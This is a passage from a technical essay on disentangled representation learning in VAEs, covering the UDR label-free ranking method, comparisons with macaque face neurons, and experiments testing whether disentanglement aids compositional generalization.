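The encoder adds noise with variance $\sigma_x^2$ to $x$ and $\sigma_y^2$ to $y$. The reconstruction error is $50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$, because $4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2 = 50$ and $1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 = 3$. The KL term limits the total precision, which in effect fixes the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$. If the product is 1, the smallest error is $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3} \approx 24.5$, which the encoder reaches by recording $x$ precisely and $y$ coarsely.

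If we rotate the code by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to compensate, the reconstructions without noise stay the same. But the error from noise becomes $30.5\sigma_x^2 + 22.5\sigma_y^2$, with a minimum of about 52.4. Both numbers in the rotated code affect the output strongly, so the encoder can no longer save precision on an unimportant one. The error is smallest, at about 23.2, for the rotation that makes the effects of the two numbers exactly orthogonal.

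Rolínek and colleagues extended the argument to nonlinear decoders by treating them as linear around each data point. Their proof assumes that the model fills unused latent dimensions with noise and encodes the others precisely, and they showed that VAEs enter this state early in training. As a control, they trained a β-VAE whose noise could be correlated across latent dimensions. On Higgins's simple shapes, its average disentanglement score was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the standard β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. The control isolates the cause well, although even 0.33 is a modest score out of 1.

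This is an inductive bias of the kind the theorem allows for, but it favors the true factors only if their effects on the pixels are roughly orthogonal and differ in strength. If two factors have equally strong effects, every rotation of them is also orthogonal, so the puzzle of horizontal and vertical position remains. The 2026 theorem by Simon and colleagues may help, but it concerns models that satisfy orthogonality everywhere, and a VAE only tends toward it.

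### Ranking models without labels

Higgins's group used this explanation to attack a practical problem from the 12,000-model study: users couldn't tell good runs from bad ones without labels. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, with Higgins as joint first author, adapted the opening of *Anna Karenina*. Disentangled representations are all alike, they proposed, while every entangled one is entangled in its own way. If the VAE's bias keeps leading to the same factors, successful runs should agree with one another. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has four steps:

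1. Train models with several settings and several random seeds per setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting but different seeds.
3. Score each pair by how well the latent dimensions of the two models match one to one.
4. Give each model the median of its pair scores.

For the third step, let $R(a,b)$ be the strength of the relationship between dimension $a$ of one model and dimension $b$ of the other, ignoring its sign. The score is

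$$\frac{1}{d_1 + d_2}\left[\sum_b \frac{\max_a R(a,b)^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)} + \sum_a \frac{\max_b R(a,b)^2}{\sum_b R(a,b)}\right]$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ count the dimensions that carry information in each model, and the outer sums include only those. Suppose that two models both code size and position separately, though in a different order. Each dimension has one perfect match and no other relationship, so the score is 1. If one of the models has rotated its code by 45 degrees, all four relationships have strength 0.71 and the score drops to 0.35.

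However, two models with the same rotation would also score 1. UDR measures agreement between runs, and agreement indicates the true factors only if the VAE's bias favors them. The method therefore depends on that bias and can't independently test it.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, covering six methods, six settings, 50 seeds and three datasets. For the two datasets with full labels, they reused models that Locatello and colleagues had trained. The average rank correlation between UDR and four metrics that need labels was 0.54, or 0.60 when the pairs of models UDR compared could also have different settings. The four metrics' average correlation with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.67. UDR thus provided a label-free signal for some of the same models in which Locatello and colleagues had looked for one and found none. It is the group's most direct answer to a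 specific criticism.

The ranking also had some practical value. In one test, an agent called COBRA had to sort colored shapes into clusters, using vision models with three values of β. COBRA needed about 66% fewer training steps to reach 90% success with the best-ranked vision model than with the worst-ranked one. Across all the vision models, the correlation between UDR and learning speed was 0.56. Part of the difference may come from β itself, as in the DARLA experiments.

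Duan and colleagues acknowledged the method's limits. They could justify its central assumption only for VAEs of this type. UDR can't detect a lone disentangled model among entangled ones, because no other model would match it. It doesn't penalize a model for missing some factors, and such models often score higher than complete ones. It also requires many training runs, although five comparisons per model gave a reasonable ranking. UDR assumes that each factor is a single number that varies along a line. This is hard to reconcile with the group's own definition, which gives a ring or a 3D rotation several dimensions.

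Where UDR and a label-based metric disagreed most, the team inspected the reconstructions and sided with UDR. This again relied on people judging images by eye, but the team may well have been right. One of their complaints about the older metrics was that these scored models against only one "canonical" set of factors, although hue and saturation describe color as validly as red, green and blue.

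### The 2022 review and the evidence from the brain

Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, gave the group's clearest answer to the theorem. They accepted that unsupervised disentanglement in the VAE setting "should be theoretically impossible", and wrote that the methods work in practice by exploiting implicit biases in the data and the learning dynamics. Because these methods don't aim at symmetry directly, the review calls them "not principled" and says they struggle to scale. It still defends them as useful approximations that preserve much of the group structure, such as the fact that an object can be moved and resized in either order with the same result. On this account, the β-VAE succeeded because its design happened to suit the usual datasets, with no guarantee that it would suit new ones.

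The review then uses neuroscience to argue that disentanglement is still the right goal. Its main evidence is a study by Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They trained β-VAEs on 2,100 faces and compared them with recordings from 159 neurons in a face-processing area of the macaque brain, made while the animals looked at the same faces. For each neuron, they measured whether a single latent dimension could account for its activity or whether several were needed. To set a ceiling, they compared small subsets of the neurons with the full set in the same way. The β-VAEs' scores did not differ significantly from this ceiling (p = 0.4345) and were better than those of every rival model, including a face-recognition network and a handcrafted model of faces. Across 400 β-VAEs, UDR scores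 had a correlation of 0.96 with how closely the models matched the neurons.

These results make it less likely that the factors a β-VAE finds are arbitrary, but they don't show whether a network can identify the true factors of an unfamiliar dataset. The factors were only moderately clear to people. When 300 raters chose a label for each latent dimension, an average of 32.1% agreed on the most popular one, against 11.82% by chance. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, later found that disentangled face models also predict human brain scans well. Other brain regions may use a different arrangement. Higgins and colleagues note in the review that neurons in the primate prefrontal cortex and hippocampus represent the variables of a task with a similar geometry but along rotated axes, so single neurons there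 do not correspond to single factors.

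## Whether disentanglement helps with new combinations

Higgins's group also expected disentangled representations to help models handle combinations of properties absent from their training data. In an appendix to their paper on ranking models, Duan and colleagues wrote that a model that had learned color and shape could reason about "fictitious objects, like pink elephants" without having seen one in training. Researchers call this ability compositional generalization. The impossibility theorem doesn't directly apply to it, because a network could have exactly the right factors and still fail to recombine them.

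### The unseen room

The best early evidence came from *SCAN*. The team first trained a β-VAE on pictures of a room containing a hat, an ice lolly or a suitcase. The wall, floor and object each had one of 16 colors. A second network then learned to turn a symbol such as "white suitcase" into a distribution over the β-VAE's codes. This distribution is narrow in the latent dimensions that matter for the symbol and as wide as the prior in the rest, so its samples show white suitcases in rooms of many colors. The second network trained on only 133 symbols, with ten pictures each. When the team asked for a white suitcase, a blue wall and a magenta floor, the system drew them correctly, although neither network had seen that combination.

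Disentanglement seemed to help the system with symbols that were not in the training set. On 50 such symbols, its accuracy was 0.79 with the most disentangled β-VAE (β = 53) and 0.42, 0.36 and 0.26 with β at 20, 1 and 0.1. For color, any of a classifier's top three guesses counted as correct, which made the scoring lenient for every model.

However, the test was easier than it sounds. The room allows 16 × 16 × 16 × 3 = 12,288 combinations of the four attributes, and the team held out 300, or about 2.4%. With so few missing, a model has usually seen rooms that differ from the new one in a single attribute. In the example above, the β-VAE had already seen white suitcases in front of blue walls, but not with a magenta floor.

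### Three tests of increasing difficulty

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero, Ludwig and colleagues at the University of Bristol removed some combinations from the training data, then tested whether models could reconstruct pictures of them. They varied the difficulty systematically, with three tests on dSprites, Higgins's dataset of simple shapes.

| Test | Missing from training | Share of the data |
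|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | Small ovals in the bottom right corner, rotated by 120 to 240 degrees | about 1/243 |
| Recombination-to-range | All squares in the right half | 1/6 |
| Extrapolation | Everything in the right half | 1/2 |

Dividing each of the five factors into three bins gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A model can pass recombination-to-element by interpolating, since its training data include ovals that are slightly larger or slightly further left. Extrapolation doesn't test recombination, because the training data include nothing in the missing positions. Recombination-to-range is the fairest test of Higgins's claim, because the training data include squares on the left and other shapes on the right, and the model has to combine "square" with "right".

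Montero and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE, β-VAEs with β at 8 and 12, and three versions of FactorVAE. None of these disentangles perfectly, so they also trained a decoder on its own, with the true factor values as input. They repeated the tests on 3D Shapes, a dataset of colored scenes. For the range test on that dataset, they left out pill-shaped objects in half of the hues.

Every model passed recombination-to-element and failed the other two tests, on both datasets, whatever its degree of disentanglement. The decoder with perfect factors had a lower numerical error on new combinations than the other models, but it also failed to draw the missing combinations. Disentanglement affected how the models failed. When the correct picture was a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled models drew the most similar shape they had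 seen there. On the easiest test, the entangled models often gave better reconstructions, and the β-VAE with β = 12 turned small ovals into circles.

The most informative result is that the decoder fails even when it is given perfect factors. Write the decoder as a function $D(s, p)$ of shape $s$ and horizontal position $p$, where $p$ runs from 0 to 1. The training pictures include squares only up to $p = 0.5$, and the other shapes at every position. Both values in the input (square, 0.8) are familiar, but no training picture constrains the output for that pair. A decoder that draws an oval for this input has the same training error as one that draws a square. A disentangled code makes the correct rule simple to express, but the training objective doesn't favor that rule over one that fits only the familiar pairs.

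Training on plain reconstruction may do too little to make a network learn how factors combine, so Montero and colleagues designed an image-composition task. The model receives two pictures and an instruction such as "shape", and must redraw the first picture with the shape from the second. The task produced fairly high disentanglement even at β = 1. The error in this table is the negative log-likelihood of the correct picture, so lower is better.

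| Test | Disentanglement score | Error in training | Error on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| Recombination-to-range | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The model in the range test was the least disentangled of the three, so this experiment alone would be weak evidence. It is more convincing because the decoder given perfect factors had failed the same kind of test.

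The study used small VAEs, toy images and three random seeds per model, and reported the most disentangled runs. I think the lack of variety in dSprites is a more important limit. It has only three shapes, so in the range test a model sees just two of them on the right, which gives it little reason to infer that any shape can appear anywhere. The results are strong evidence that disentanglement is not sufficient in networks and datasets of this kind, but they don't show what would happen with thousands of shapes. Montero and colleagues suggested that a rich enough training environment might make disentanglement unnecessary. They also suggested an alternative, that disentanglement is necessary but a model also needs a mechanism for binding the factors together while keeping them independent.

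### Encoders fail too

The decoder with perfect factors showed that decoders can fail, but encoders might still work properly. In 2019, Nick Watters and colleagues at DeepMind reported that disentangled models encoded unseen combinations correctly, though only on a simple dataset with two factors. Montero, Bowers and colleagues examined the codes on harder data in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022). They used the image-composition task to obtain models with disentanglement scores typically above 0.95, then ran range tests on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, which contains pictures of objects on a robot arm.

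The encoders failed as well. They tended to give unseen combinations codes that overlapped with those of familiar ones, most clearly on dSprites and 3D Shapes. The reconstructions usually had the right position or color but the wrong shape. Montero and colleagues also replicated the earlier success, using the same decoder design as Watters. When the training pictures showed circles everywhere except in the middle, the encoder gave circles in the middle the correct codes. But when the team added a second shape and removed only one of the two from the middle, the encoder failed.

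Labels didn't solve the problem either. Montero and colleagues trained encoders to output the true factor values, which forces the output to be disentangled, but the encoders still gave wrong values for unseen combinations. This is a serious difficulty for Higgins's program, because answering one criticism would not answer the other. Even a method that fully solved finding the factors without labels would not have produced compositional generalization in these networks.

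The models did succeed in some range tests, depending on which factors the test combined. In 3D Shapes, the floor color and the wall color affect different pixels, so a model can learn a separate rule for each and handle new pairs of colors without difficulty. When Montero and colleagues left warm-colored floors with cold-colored walls out of the training data, the models reconstructed them correctly. By contrast, shape and position together determine whether a given pixel is white, so the model has to learn how the two factors interact.

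This distinction also helps explain why SCAN succeeded. Its example of an unseen room with a magenta floor was easy because few combinations were missing and the floor occupied its own pixels. A pink elephant is harder because its color and shape affect the same pixels, as they do in the pill-shaped objects that the models couldn't draw in unfamiliar colors.

The problem also affected models other than VAEs. Schott, von Kügelgen, Locatello and colleagues (2021) tested 17 learning approaches in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. According to Montero and colleagues, these models had moderate success on some artificial datasets, such as 3D Shapes, but did much worse on more realistic data and harder tests.

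### What built-in symmetry would guarantee

An argument in the 2022 review by Higgins and colleagues could answer this criticism. A network that respects a symmetry by construction needs to learn only part of its domain. With one mirror symmetry, for example, it needs to learn only half, and it handles the mirror images automatically, even if they lie outside the training data.

For the missing squares, the relevant symmetry is a sideways shift. Let $T_t$ be the operation that moves a picture to the right by $t$. A decoder with this symmetry built in satisfies

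$$D(s,\, p + t) = T_t\, D(s, p)$$

for every shape and position. Once it can draw a square at 0.3, it can draw one at 0.8, because $D(\text{square}, 0.8) = T_{0.5}\, D(\text{square}, 0.3)$. The equation rules out the decoder that draws an oval there. An encoder with the matching property would also give the unseen square the correct code.

Ordinary disentangling VAEs have no such guarantee, because they don't optimize for symmetry directly. Their training can make the equation hold approximately for familiar combinations, but the range test concerns unfamiliar ones. Meeting the group's 2018 definition of disentanglement would not be enough either, because that definition constrains the encoder but not the decoder.

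Several of the networks in these experiments had some symmetry built in through convolutional layers, which the review describes as equivariant to shifts. But they also had fully connected layers between the convolutions and the code. The review notes that such layers aren't compatible with any particular symmetry, so the code isn't guaranteed to be equivariant. Building in the right symmetry is also harder for color than for position. A shift moves the whole picture, but to recolor an object without changing the wall behind it, a network has to identify which pixels belong to the object.

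Experiments with symmetry-based VAEs have been discouraging so far. Montero and colleagues tested Commutative LieGroupVAE, which learns a group of transformations along with the code. On 3D Shapes it handled new pairs of floor and wall colors but failed when shape was one of the factors. Tonnaer, Holenderski and Menkovski (2023) tested a VAE designed to meet the symmetry-based definition, and it helped on one simple dataset but not on the others. These results show that encouraging a model to learn symmetries is not enough to obtain the benefit. They don't refute the review's argument, which concerns symmetries built into the whole network.

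The review doesn't discuss the negative results from the most direct tests of recombination. Neither the preprint nor the journal version cites the 2021 paper by Montero and colleagues, who had thanked Higgins for discussions and feedback. The omission matters because the review does cite favorable evidence on transfer, data efficiency and visual imagination, including DARLA and SCAN.

### Objects and variety in the training data

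Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, obtained better results with Slot Attention, a different kind of model. It divides a picture among several "slots", ideally one per object, and draws each slot's contents separately. This builds in the assumption that some pixels belong together, without requiring a separate latent dimension for each property.

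The model passed the 3D Shapes test that the disentangled models had failed. Its pixel error on pills in unseen colors was 9.76, compared with 180.34 for a Wasserstein autoencoder, a relative of the VAE. The team considered errors below 20 on this dataset practically invisible.

It did less well on dSprites hearts in unseen rotations. The model seemed to identify the shape and the angle but drew the heart poorly. Montero and colleagues suspected that the cause was missing local features. The small dip at the top of a heart looks different at every angle, so removing half the rotations also removes features that appear nowhere else in the data.

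To test this explanation, they built a dataset from the 12 pentominoes, shapes made of five equal squares. All the shapes have only straight edges and right angles, so a model can learn from some of them how a corner looks at any rotation and apply that to the others. They removed half of the rotations for four of the shapes and trained a simplified model with a single slot for the foreground. It drew the missing rotations well, with an error of 2.15, against 10.55 for the Wasserstein autoencoder. It could also draw shapes it had never seen, with an error of 2.63 when three of the 12 shapes were left out of training and 6.37 when six were left out.

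The model achieved this without a conventionally disentangled representation. A linear classifier could not identify the shape from the model's representation. A nonlinear one reached 97.7% accuracy on familiar combinations but only 49.92% on the held-out ones, even though the model could draw them. So disentanglement was not necessary for drawing new combinations in this experiment, and the earlier work had found that it was not sufficient. The evidence is preliminary because the team used one random seed per test and only artificial images.

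Theorists have meanwhile tried to determine which decoders must generalize. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady et al., 2025) assumes that parts of the same concept, such as a single object, interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. It proves that this assumption can support both disentanglement and compositional generalization. The theory gives a formal reason for treating objects separately and, unlike the 2018 definition, places a condition on the decoder.

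In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that training on a wider variety of combinations also helped models generalize to new ones, while simply adding more data did not. With enough variety, the models developed representations that were sums of separate contributions from each factor. This resembles disentanglement, although the factors needn't line up with individual latent dimensions. Large pretrained vision models only partly had this structure. The result fits the suspicion that three shapes were too few in the dSprites tests. It also suggests that some of the structure Higgins wanted to impose can arise from sufficiently varied data.

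### The review's doubts about black-box models

In their 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues called it "increasingly unlikely" that the high-dimensional, uninterpretable representations of large black-box models were the answer for general intelligence, because such models had problems with data efficiency, generalization, transfer and robustness. Higgins was working with large models herself by then. In *Selection-Inference* (2022), she, Antonia Creswell and Murray Shanahan split logical reasoning into steps that a language model could carry out one at a time.

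The review was too doubtful about what black-box models could do. By December 2026, large models trained without any explicit pressure toward disentanglement had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The review's point about data efficiency has held up better, since these models learn from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Their success is also only partial evidence against the importance of symmetry, because many of them are transformers, and the review counts the permutation symmetry of attention blocks among the reasons transformers work so well.
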